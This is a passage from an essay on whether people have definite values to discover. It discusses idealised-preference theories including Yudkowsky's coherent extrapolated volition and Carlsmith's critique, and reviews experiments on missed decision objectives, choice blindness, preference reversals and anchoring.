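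The other difficulty is that the result may depend on the order in which the woman learns things. Suppose she starts with a weight of 0.5 for pay. A lonely year in a strange city would move her weight halfway towards 0.2, and a year in debt would move it halfway towards 1. If the lonely year comes first, her weight falls to 0.35 and then rises to 0.675. If the year in debt comes first, it rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.475. Job A is the better choice only when her weight is above about 0.56, so after the same two experiences she should take job A in the first case and job B in the second. Repeating the experiences wouldn't help, because if she kept alternating between them, her weight would end up swinging between about 0.47 and 0.73.

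These numbers depend on the assumption that each new experience partly overwrites the effect of earlier ones. If she instead gave her starting view and both experiences equal weight, her final view would be the average of 0.5, 0.2 and 1, or about 0.57, whichever experience came first. Defenders of full-information accounts could say that an ideal reasoner would learn this way. But they would then have to explain why this way is ideal, and they can't get that explanation from the facts about the two jobs.

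Dorsey argues that both sides in this debate overlook that idealisation can play very different roles in a theory of what is good for a person. The examples here support him. Full information is a convincing standard for correcting Lonnie's mistake about milk, but a much less convincing way to produce a weight that the woman doesn't yet have.

### Experiences that change what a person values

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a related problem about real choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul called an experience transformative when it teaches a person something she couldn't have learned any other way and also changes what she cares about. She imagined someone with a single chance to become a vampire, whose vampire friends all say that they love it and that a human can't possibly understand. Paul thought having a first child can be similar. A person deciding whether to have one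 can't assign a value to the outcome by imagining what it would be like, and her preferences may change when she becomes a parent.

Suppose that after a few years in job A the woman would be used to being alone and would give pay a weight of 0.7, while after a few years in job B she would give it 0.4. The first weight favours job A and the second favours job B, so whichever job she took, she would later think she had chosen correctly. Her satisfaction would be real, but she couldn't use it in advance to decide which job to take.

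She could ask people who have taken similar jobs, and many economists would say she should rely on their reports. Paul responds that she can't learn from other people's satisfaction how she would respond, and that deciding only on such evidence means setting aside her own view of what she wants from her life. This seems too strict for ordinary decisions, where people sensibly rely on friends' advice. It also seems possible to prefer one later self to another, as when someone refuses a drug that she knows she would come to love. But Paul is right that after learning from the reports how satisfied each later self would be, the woman still has to decide whether satisfaction should guide her choice. Paul suggests that people can sometimes choose an experience partly to discover who they will become.

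### Coherent extrapolated volition

Brandt and Railton never expected anyone to carry out their idealisations in full, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed that a machine should try. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he asks what a superintelligent AI should aim at if its builders could give it any goal. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this isn't helping Fred by handing him box A, because Fred wanted it only for the diamond. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to choose box A, from his volition, which is what he would want if he knew better.

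The AI would start from a model of Fred's mind, add knowledge that Fred lacks, and work out what he would then want. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't yet say how, writing that the AI "does . . . something complicated" and produces an account of Fred's volition. He did say that the extrapolation should show what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. Being more the people we wished we were goes beyond having more information. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If Fred would reject the plan once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of Fred's volition.

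Yudkowsky expected the extrapolation to be unreliable in places and described three ways in which it could be:

- Spread means that the result is unpredictable, because a person could end up wanting quite different things.
- Muddle means that the person contradicts himself, like someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't.
- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

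The order of the woman's two difficult years would create spread, and Paul's vampires are at a considerable distance from their human selves. Yudkowsky responded cautiously, proposing that the AI require much more agreement before actively doing something than before preventing something. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, he thought this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. He also proposed that the AI stop or call a programmer instead of guessing if the extrapolation became too chaotic. He soon had doubts about building the rules on agreement into the first version, since they might make it too hard to correct the programmers' choices.

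The word "coherent" in the name refers to agreement between people. A strong wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, says that the AI should leave people alone where their extrapolated wishes disagree, as they might about pizza toppings. If the wishes agree on nothing, the designers have probably defined extrapolation badly and should reconsider their definition. This advice is reasonable, but the page acknowledges a risk. Designers who keep trying new definitions until one gives sensible answers may end up with the first definition whose faults they can't see. The page also says that the proposal is far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at an advanced AI.

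Whether one person's extrapolations agree must be settled before asking whether different people's do, because a person whose extrapolations point in several directions has no single volition to compare with anyone else's. Yudkowsky left open whether a person's extrapolations would diverge in this way. The AI he proposed could replace its first method of extrapolation with one that people would prefer on reflection. He noted that different first methods might lead to different final ones, each of which people would prefer when extrapolated by that method, or they might all lead to much the same result.

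### Which ideal self should she trust?

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines views on which a person's values are whatever an idealised version of her would value. Carlsmith, a philosopher who had been inclined to accept such a view, points out that it owes part of its appeal to easy cases. Someone who wants his new puppy to be happy, and doesn't know it is a robot without feelings, is making a mistake by his own standards. But a person who wants a colleague to suffer, and wishes she didn't want this, isn't wrong about any fact. To idealise her, someone has to decide which of the two desires should give way.

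Carlsmith assumes that people don't have a definite goal written somewhere in their heads, so idealisation can't just add knowledge and intelligence while keeping that goal fixed. It has to produce the goal as well as serve it. We then have to distinguish changes that improve a person's view of her ends from changes that merely replace those ends. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would say that it opened her eyes. It isn't obvious which version of her is the ideal one.

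Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure. The first is to find one that is right for everybody, and full information is the best candidate. But if a person can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts she knows now, it is hard to see how she could do so with more facts. A being that knew everything would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain their appeal to anyone with a smaller brain. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies, and he doesn't know whether he should defer to the other version.

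A second way is to let the person choose the procedure by her present attitudes. But these may conflict as much as her other desires do. This also treats her present opinions about procedure as infallible, although she might reconsider them if she saw where they led. The third way is to appeal to the attitudes she would have once idealised, but that is circular. Many procedures would pass this test, because people usually approve of the process that led them to their values. The woman who would be content in either job has the same problem on a smaller scale. Adding further checks doesn't solve it either, because even if ten copies of her thought for a thousand years, she could still ask why not a hundred copies, or a million years.

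Carlsmith concludes that a person has to decide for herself which of her possible selves to listen to. He suggests treating them as advisers, whom she may trust less as they become harder to understand. Reflection can still be useful if he is right. Almost any sensible procedure would tell the man about the robot, and as Carlsmith says, hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. The problem Carlsmith raises is most serious where sensible procedures disagree and the person has no settled view about which to use.

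### When would reflection converge?

For reflection to settle the woman's weight completely, several things would have to be true of her:

1. She could take in what each life is like without losing the ability to judge the others.
2. The order in which she learned things would stop making a difference in the end.
3. The different procedures she might reasonably use would lead to the same weight.
4. At some point, further reflection would stop changing the result.

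Even this wouldn't guarantee that she should trust the result. Carlsmith raises the possibility that every path to full information includes an idea that takes over anyone who encounters it. The paths would then converge because of that idea's effect, not because of anything she wanted. So she also needs a reason to regard the changes along the way as corrections. The easiest changes to defend are those that remove a false belief on which a desire depended, as with the man and his robot. Changes she can understand and accept in advance are also good candidates, which is why Yudkowsky was more willing to rely on volitions at a short distance.

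Settling a particular decision takes much less, because different ways of reflecting could give her different weights and still all favour the same job. But if the weights ranged from 0.45 to 0.7, reflection would narrow the question without answering it. So whether a person's reflections converge is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one decision to the next.

When a person has no firm view on a question, she can reasonably assume that all good courses of reflection would lead her to the same answer. If there is a single answer, she gains by following it, and if there isn't, no outcome is a mistake. The assumption is riskier when she does have a firm view. Suppose she is sure that she wants to stay near her brother, and one long course of reflection would change her mind but other equally good ones would not. By following that one, she would give up something she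 cares about for a conclusion she could easily not have reached.

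## How complete are the objectives that people list?

The woman with two job offers can reflect only on ends that she has thought of. Suppose she gives pay a weight of 0.7 and company 0.3, so job A beats job B by 6.5 to 5.2, but she has forgotten how much she wants to live near her brother. On nearness to him, job A scores 2 and job B scores 9. If this deserves a fifth of the total weight, and pay and company share the rest in the same proportions as before, the totals change:

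- Job A: 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.6
- Job B: 0.8 × 5.2 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.96

By leaving her brother out, she gives him a weight of zero and takes the wrong job.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how often people leave out objectives in this way. They defined an objective as anything a person wants to achieve by making a decision. They distinguished fundamental objectives, which are ends in themselves for the situation at hand, from means objectives, but counted both together because the same objective may be a means for one student and an end for another. For example, some people study to earn more and others because they enjoy knowing things. The results are therefore only partly about final ends.

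### List, tick, match and rank

The first study used MBA students from eight American universities, 62 of whom completed it correctly. They imagined they were still choosing a business school and wrote down every objective that mattered to them. Then they saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as "availability of electives" and "geographic location", and ticked the ones relevant to them. Next they matched their own objectives to the ticked ones. One entry could match several items, so a student who wrote a very general objective could get credit for all the specific ones it covered. Finally, they ranked their ten most important objectives.

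On average, the students wrote down 7.4 objectives and ticked 13.6. They matched 6.0 of the ticked objectives to their own lists and had missed the other 7.6. Of the students, 71% had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked most important, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first. Laziness doesn't seem to explain the omissions, because students who wrote short lists did not go on to recognise more missed objectives than the others.

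The second study repeated the procedure with 70 executive MBA students, who ticked an average of 14.3 objectives, of which they had missed 7.7. This time the students circled their top ten and ranked them by email about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of the students, 35% had missed their most important objective, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five.

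In the third study, first-year MBA students looking for summer internships had a week to think about their objectives. The researchers encouraged them to consult other people and sent a reminder halfway through. The 28 who finished still missed an average of 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 for importance and the ones they had listed 7.4.

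Bond and colleagues concluded that people miss about half of their objectives, and that the missed ones are almost as important as the rest. The estimate of half is well supported and may even be too low, because some students were generous in their matching. One matched "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" to an item about meeting senior managers. The claim about importance is a little too strong. In the first study, students missed an average of 1.4 of their top five objectives but 2.6 of the next five, so they were better at remembering what mattered most. In the second study, they missed 54% of all the objectives they ticked but only 38% of their top ten.

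### Keeney's way of drawing objectives out

Ralph Keeney had already developed a method for helping people list their objectives, and he used it at a large company. Seagate Technology, a maker of disc drives, had bought about a dozen software firms and needed to give them a common purpose. In 1995 Keeney began working with the new software company, and he interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each:

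1. He asked each executive to talk freely about objectives, hopes and plans for the company, and noted every statement that expressed an objective.
2. He asked about areas that the executive had barely mentioned, such as customers, shareholders, society and the executive's own career.
3. He sent each executive a written list of these objectives, with a diagram showing which ones served as means to others, and invited changes.
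4. He combined the 12 lists into one and presented it to the group.

The combined list had 39 specific objectives. Each executive had mentioned 14 of them on average, or 36%, and only one had mentioned more than half. The executives were well informed, had plenty of time and had Keeney to prompt them, so the case suggests that the students' omissions were not due only to the classroom setting. But it is weaker evidence about individuals, because the executives agreed as a group that the list represented what the company wanted and did not each mark the objectives that mattered to them. An executive who never mentioned society may not have cared about it.

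Keeney and his colleagues also advise analysts to ask why each objective is important, the same question Hume puts to the man who exercises. The answers help when analysts combine the objectives in a formula. If someone wants to learn a skill only because it will raise her salary, including both the skill and the salary counts the same benefit twice.

### Which prompts helped

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked students to list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them a master list, and then asked why they had missed some of the objectives on it. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% said in one way or another that they had thought too narrowly, and 36% said that they hadn't thought hard enough. Only 6% said they could not put their objectives into words.

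The researchers also looked for narrow thinking in their earlier data. They sorted the objectives on each master list into four categories, then ranked the categories for each student by how many objectives the student had come up with in each. In the first business-school study, students had thought of an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. The researchers calculated that these figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36 if the categories made no difference. But this comparison does not account for chance. If a student has three relevant objectives in each of four categories and an independent 50% chance of remembering each one, she will remember 1.5 per category on average. Her best category will still average about 2.4 and her worst about 0.6, because the best and worst are chosen after the results are known. The pattern in the data is therefore close to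 what chance alone would produce.

The experiments with prompts are more informative. In one, 20 doctoral students listed their objectives for a dissertation topic, then got a second chance with category headings, such as personal objectives after graduating. They added an average of 4.5 objectives to their original 7.25, but the second chance may have helped them more than the headings did. So another experiment gave 158 MBA students only one attempt, each with either blank lines, category headings or four sample objectives. Students with headings listed an average of 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those with blank lines, but both groups missed an average of 7.9 objectives from the master list. The extra entries made the lists more detailed but not more complete. Students who saw the samples missed 10.8. Memory researchers have similarly found that seeing part of a list makes the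 rest harder to recall.

The largest experiment gave 295 MBA students a second chance to list their objectives for an internship. One group simply reviewed their lists. The others first read a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives and can usually think of more. The students had started with 6.4 objectives on average, and then added the following:

| What the students had to do | Objectives added | Students who added any |
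|---|---|---|
| Review the list, no warning | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning, add any others | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, add any others, with category headings | 3.56 | 81.4% |

Most of the difference came from the warning. Adding headings had little further effect, and the gap between 2.77 and 3.56 could be due to chance. People listed more objectives when given a higher target, so Bond and colleagues recommend asking people to roughly double their first list.

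The students rated their added objectives about as important as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28). The warning may have influenced these ratings, because it told the students that the objectives people miss at first are just as important as the others. The dissertation study is better evidence that people aren't just padding their lists. The doctoral students' packet didn't include this message, and they rated their added objectives 7.3 and their original ones 7.7.

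Later research found similar results outside business schools. *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning* (Haag, Zürcher and Lienert, 2019) studied 71 people with a stake in decisions about wastewater systems in Switzerland. Without help, participants stated 3.3 objectives on average and consistently missed some that they later considered important. With a master list, the average rose to 12. Category headings and an exercise in taking other people's perspectives did not help substantially. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) found that people also miss options, identifying less than half of the alternatives open to them when the full set wasn't obvious.

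For most personal decisions, nobody has written a master list. A language model could produce one in seconds, but Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, found that AI-generated sets of objectives for organisations and public policy were highly flawed. Most objectives made sense individually, but the sets were repetitive and omitted important considerations. *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins*, a summary of this research from MCI, Siebert's business school, reports their advice that people should write their own list before they see the model's. The experiment with sample objectives also supports writing one's own list first.

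### Did the list remind people or persuade them?

All these counts treat a ticked objective as one the person already had. But a student who ticks "personal growth potential" may never have cared about it until she saw it on the master list. In that case she hadn't missed anything, and the list gave her a new objective.

Bond and colleagues considered a version of this objection, that students ticked extra items to look thorough. They replied that the students were anonymous, and that people would be unlikely to give high ratings to objectives they had ticked for show. In the internship study, they also checked this directly by adding two other objectives when the students rated their own, about five days after ticking them. One, about mentoring other employees, was not on the master list, and no student had mentioned it. The other, about improving communication skills, was on the list, but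 only five students had ticked it. These objectives received average ratings of 2.9 and 4.7, well below the 6.8 for the missed objectives. The week's delay in the second study is less helpful here, because those students had already circled their top ten right after matching.

So people don't endorse whatever they read. But this doesn't show that they held an objective before they read it, because someone can sincerely give a high rating to an objective she has just adopted. The runner who wants a carbon-fibre plate as soon as she hears of one would tick it and rate it highly. To distinguish objectives people already held from those they had just adopted, researchers could ask people for their objectives again months later without the list, or check whether the ticked objectives affect what they choose. Neither paper by Bond and colleagues includes such a test.

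The best evidence that people already had at least some of the objectives comes from prompts that didn't suggest any particular ones. The internship students who read the warning and had no target added almost three objectives each, though the warning didn't mention any. With only headings to help, the doctoral students recovered on average 2.9 of the 12.3 relevant objectives they had missed on their first attempt, or about a quarter. Some of the objectives people added may also have been invented, since people who have to think of nine more will try to find something to write, but the doctoral students had no target to meet.

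Of the three diagnoses, these results best support inarticulacy, if the term covers people who can't bring an end to mind as well as those who can't find words for it. Ignorance explains less, because in the largest experiment, students who had already chosen an internship listed no more objectives than students who were still looking, so making the decision had not taught them what they wanted from it. The objectives that people recognised only when they saw the master list could reflect either inarticulacy or indeterminacy. Nobody in these studies had to say how much of one objective they would give up for another. With a complete list, the woman would remember her brother, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give him.

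Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the omissions lead to worse decisions. The woman might feel drawn to job B because of her brother even if she left him off her list. Whether a list matters depends partly on whether people choose for the reasons they can state.

### Do people know why they chose?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often don't know what influenced their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In another study, people memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently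 unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but they explained that it was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders asked to guess what influences such judgements gave much the same explanations as the participants. They concluded that people usually explain their choices by working out a plausible cause, as an observer would, rather than by looking inward. On this view, an explanation is right only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

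Critics replied that these experiments asked people for something they could not have known. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the researchers found the effect by comparing many people, while each participant saw only one case. In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested that the shoppers might have inspected the stockings from left to right and switched to each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. If so, a shopper who said she had compared the quality was telling the truth, and position mattered only because it decided which pair came last. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people accurately report what they are attending to at the time, but are less accurate when they have to reconstruct it later.

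Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing people on something they certainly knew a few seconds earlier. In their 2005 study, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then gave them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the 15 rounds, he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these rounds, and in at most 26% when the researchers included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. In the other rounds, participants explained a choice they had not made. Some cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as earrings, and their explanations were about as detailed and confident as those for real choices. The researchers called this choice blindness.

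Hall and Johansson later found the same thing with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In a 2012 survey on moral questions, they secretly reversed two of each person's answers, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own. A 2014 experiment suggests that a false explanation can also affect what people want. Participants who accepted a swapped face tended to prefer that face when they chose again.

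Choice blindness shows that a fluent reason doesn't prove that the person chose for that reason, or even that she made the choice. She may still have had a reason when she chose. For example, she may have preferred the first face for its smile and then forgotten which face she picked, which is easy when both are strangers and nothing depends on the answer. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and been too polite to mention it. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 with an interviewer who guided some participants through a careful description of how they had chosen, and these participants detected 80% of the swaps. This suggests that much of the failure to notice swaps comes from poor attention or memory, which better questioning can partly repair.

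People also explain their choices more accurately when nobody is deceiving them and the reasons are easy to see. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, by Morris, Carlson and colleagues, asked people to choose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then to say how they had chosen. It used computer models to infer each person's method from their choices and compared this with the person's own account. Across five studies, accuracy varied a lot, but many people were highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. So if the woman had chosen between many pairs of jobs, she might well be able to say how much weight she had given to pay. That would still not show that she had this weight in mind before she started choosing.

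## Do people's answers survive a change in the question?

Suppose the woman with two job offers now says that pay deserves a weight of 0.7. One way to check whether she held that weight all along is to ask her the question in another form. If she has a definite weight, equivalent questions should lead to the same ranking of the jobs, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale should both show the same parcel to be heavier. Slovic calls this requirement procedure invariance in *The Construction of Preference*. He reviewed two decades of experiments in which people violated it and concluded that they often construct their preferences as they answer.

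### Questions that shape the answer

In *Knowing What You Want* (1980), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein described how survey questions can shape the answers of people who don't know what they want. A confusing question may produce random answers, and a leading one may push everybody in the same direction. If a question implies that respondents should have a clear opinion, their answers may be more extreme than anything they believe. The paper challenged researchers' usual assumption that respondents have fairly definite opinions, even if they haven't yet put them into words or numbers, and that careful questions will bring these out unchanged.

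In 1991 Fischhoff contrasted two views of survey respondents. On one view, they already have an answer to almost any question about their values, and the researcher only has to ask it properly. On the other, they have a few basic values and settled opinions on familiar matters, and must work out everything else when asked. A researcher who wrongly assumes the first view will read too much into what people say, while one who wrongly assumes the second may read too little into it and try to help people form opinions they already had. Fischhoff thought people were most likely to have ready answers on familiar topics that they care about and have heard others discuss, and whose consequences are few and certain. The woman cares a great deal about her choice of job, but both lives are unfamiliar to her.

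Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, defend the second view. They argue that people can't know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to infer specific preferences from more basic values, using whatever cues are available. Advertisers and politicians can supply those cues as easily as counsellors can.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

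The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Consider two bets:

- The likely bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Suppose a man prefers to play the likely bet. Asked for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet if he owned it, he says $4 for the likely bet and $7 for the long shot. If these prices are accurate, he finds the likely bet as good as $4 and the long shot as good as $7. He would rather have $7 than $4, so he should prefer the long shot, but he chose the likely bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

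In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) predicted that people would choose a likely bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. They had 173 students choose between bets in pairs and, about an hour later, name a selling price for each bet separately. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likely bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. Students who reversed their preference had rated it just as strong as those who didn't, so they weren't simply indifferent between the bets. A model in which people have a true ranking but sometimes report it wrongly could not reproduce the results at any error rates.

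In a later experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money after long individual instructions. Six reversed at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. The experimenter then interviewed 11 students and tried to talk them out of reversing. If necessary, he explained that he could exploit them as the dealer exploited the stamp collector. In the example above, he would sell the man the long shot for $7, swap it for the likely bet and buy that back for $4, leaving the man $3 poorer without having played either bet. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so after hearing about this scheme, and two refused to change anything. Most of them therefore accepted that something was wrong, but we still can't tell which answer was the mistake. The man could become consistent either by lowering his price for the long shot or by choosing to play it.

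Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the test with customers at a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, the first bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Customers chose them about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the first bet asked a higher price for the second.

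The economists David Grether and Charles Plott didn't expect preference reversals to survive proper controls. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they worked from a list of thirteen criticisms and possible flaws. For example, participants might have had too little money at stake, asked high prices out of a habit of bargaining, or behaved oddly because psychologists were running the experiment. Grether and Plott paid people according to their decisions, let them say they were indifferent, and ran the sessions as economists, but still found many reversals. Other economists raised the payoffs or put the money on a desk in front of the participants. This lowered the rate of reversals somewhat in one study but didn't eliminate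 them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic did not think people who reverse their preferences are necessarily irrational. Exact pricing is hard, and a rough method may do nearly as well in a world that isn't designed to exploit its errors. But they warned researchers against inferring a person's utility function from either prices or choices, since the two can give different functions.

### Why prices and choices disagree

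In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman looked for the source of the reversals by also having people choose between each bet and a sum of cash between the two prices. Suppose they offered the man who priced the long shot at $7 a choice between that bet and $5. If he took the $5, he had overpriced the long shot, judged by his own choices. If he took the long shot but preferred $5 to the likely bet, his choices were circular. Only 10% of the reversals were of this kind. In the other 90%, people's prices were inconsistent with their choices, and overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two thirds of all reversals.

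Slovic's main explanation is that people give more weight to information that comes in the same units as the answer. To price a bet, they start from the prize, which is already in dollars, and adjust downwards for the odds. They don't adjust enough, which inflates the price of a bet with a $16 prize more than one with a $4 prize. As this explanation predicts, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were items like restaurant dinners and cinema passes instead of cash. Reversals also occur without risk. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash value on the later one.

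Choices have a bias of their own, so we can't treat prices as bad translations and trust choices instead. Nor can we assume that the man definitely prefers the likely bet and just can't express that preference in dollars. In 1988, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes. One would reduce annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same figures with one missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

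The more expensive programme saves 70 extra lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 each. Most people who chose between the programmes were apparently willing to pay that, but almost nobody who filled in a number was. Slovic suggests that people who choose look for a reason that is easy to defend, such as "it saves more lives". People who have to supply a number can't avoid weighing lives against money. In a related experiment by Julie Irwin and colleagues, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% of them reversed in this way.

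The woman could contradict herself in a similar way. Job A scores 8 for pay and 3 for company, and job B scores 4 and 8. When asked which job she wants, she may choose B because friends matter more to her than money, which implies a weight for pay below 0.56. Then someone asks what pay score would make job B as good as job A, and she says 6. If *w* is the weight for pay, then 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*) equals 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*), so *w* is 5/7, or about 0.71. At that weight, job B with its real pay score of 4 is worse than job A. Neither question is obviously the right one to ask.

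### Arbitrary starting numbers

If people work out a value by adjusting from a starting point, the starting point may affect the result. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students items such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories, and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their own social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy something. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with about $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

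Yet almost every student offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely and his colleagues found the same pattern when they paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise. People who first considered doing it for 50 cents later demanded about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 for those who first considered 10 cents. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises. An economist who saw only how a person's demands changed with the length of the noise might conclude that the person had a well-defined preference, even though a number the experimenters picked had helped set the amounts demanded.

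Other researchers have had trouble reproducing effects of this size. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects of starting numbers on what people would pay for ordinary goods, and none on how they valued lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof (2020) found no effect in a large sample when they asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price. But a 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate effect overall.

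So starting numbers probably influence valuations under some conditions, but the keyboard experiment is a poor guide to how much. The weaker results show only that an irrelevant number had little effect on people's valuations, not that people had precise values all along. It would still be unwise to begin by asking the woman whether her weight for pay is above 0.8.

### Does practice reveal what people want?

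In 1996 Plott proposed a more optimistic account, the discovered preference hypothesis. He thought that people have consistent preferences but can't immediately act on them in an unfamiliar task. At first they respond impulsively and pay attention to the wrong things. With practice, feedback and a reason to take care, they find out what they want, and their choices come to resemble those that standard economic theory predicts. On this account, reversals are beginners' errors, and people's first answers reflect ignorance of preferences they already have.

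Market experiments give Plott some support. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, varied incentives, repetition and feedback in market and non-market settings. Slovic, citing an earlier version of this work, wrote that reversals disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that reversals were reduced. Markets alone may not eliminate reversals, since Marc Knez and Vernon Smith still observed them in 1986 when participants could trade bets.

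People's preferences also become more stable with experience, even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) first presented 84 students with annoying noises 20 times, varying the loudness, length and payment. Some students only read descriptions, and some also heard the noises. Others chose between two noises each time, with easy choices for one group and real trade-offs for another. All the students then compared ten new noises in every possible pair. Preferences stabilised fastest among those who had faced the trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that people construct preferences when they are new to something and develop stable ones with experience. In their example, a first-time parent can't tell whether a heavy pushchair is sturdy or just hard to manoeuvre, but a parent who has owned one knows that she wants a light one.

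But growing consistency does not show that people have discovered what they prefer. A trader who loses money whenever his prices and choices conflict has a good reason to make them agree, but he can stop the losses by changing either one. Someone may also settle on an early answer and stick to it, as people given starting numbers in the noise experiments seemed to do. To support Plott, researchers would have to show that people who start with different answers end up with the same preference, and not simply because they copy one another.

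In 2003, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that participants in repeated auctions for lotteries moved their bids towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. A person can't learn how much she likes taking risks from the price other people pay for a lottery, so if she adjusts her bid to match it, the market is shaping her valuation rather than revealing it. Practice makes answers more consistent, but there is much less evidence that it brings them closer to a preference people already had.

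### Ends that people pursue only once

Even if Plott is right about bets and wine, his hypothesis is hard to extend to choosing a career or deciding to have a child. An auction may run ten times in an hour without changing the participants much. A woman choosing between two jobs can't spend thirty years in one, return to her present age and try the other. Even if she could, both lives would have changed her by the time she compared them, a problem Sobel and Rosati raised for fully informed advisers.

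She would also lack the kind of feedback that Grether and Cox's participants had. They could see what an inconsistent price cost them, because money was a measure that did not depend on their taste for either bet. If the woman's final end is happiness and she hasn't specified what that means, she can't tell from anything that happens in job A how close she has come to it.

Practice can help with parts of such a decision. She has probably turned down overtime to see friends, or cancelled on them to meet a deadline, and she may have learned from dozens of small choices like these roughly how much an evening with friends is worth to her. She can't just multiply that value by the number of evenings in a career, because her only free evening in a week may be worth far more to her than a fifth one. Still, these small trade-offs are better evidence than a first guess at a weight.

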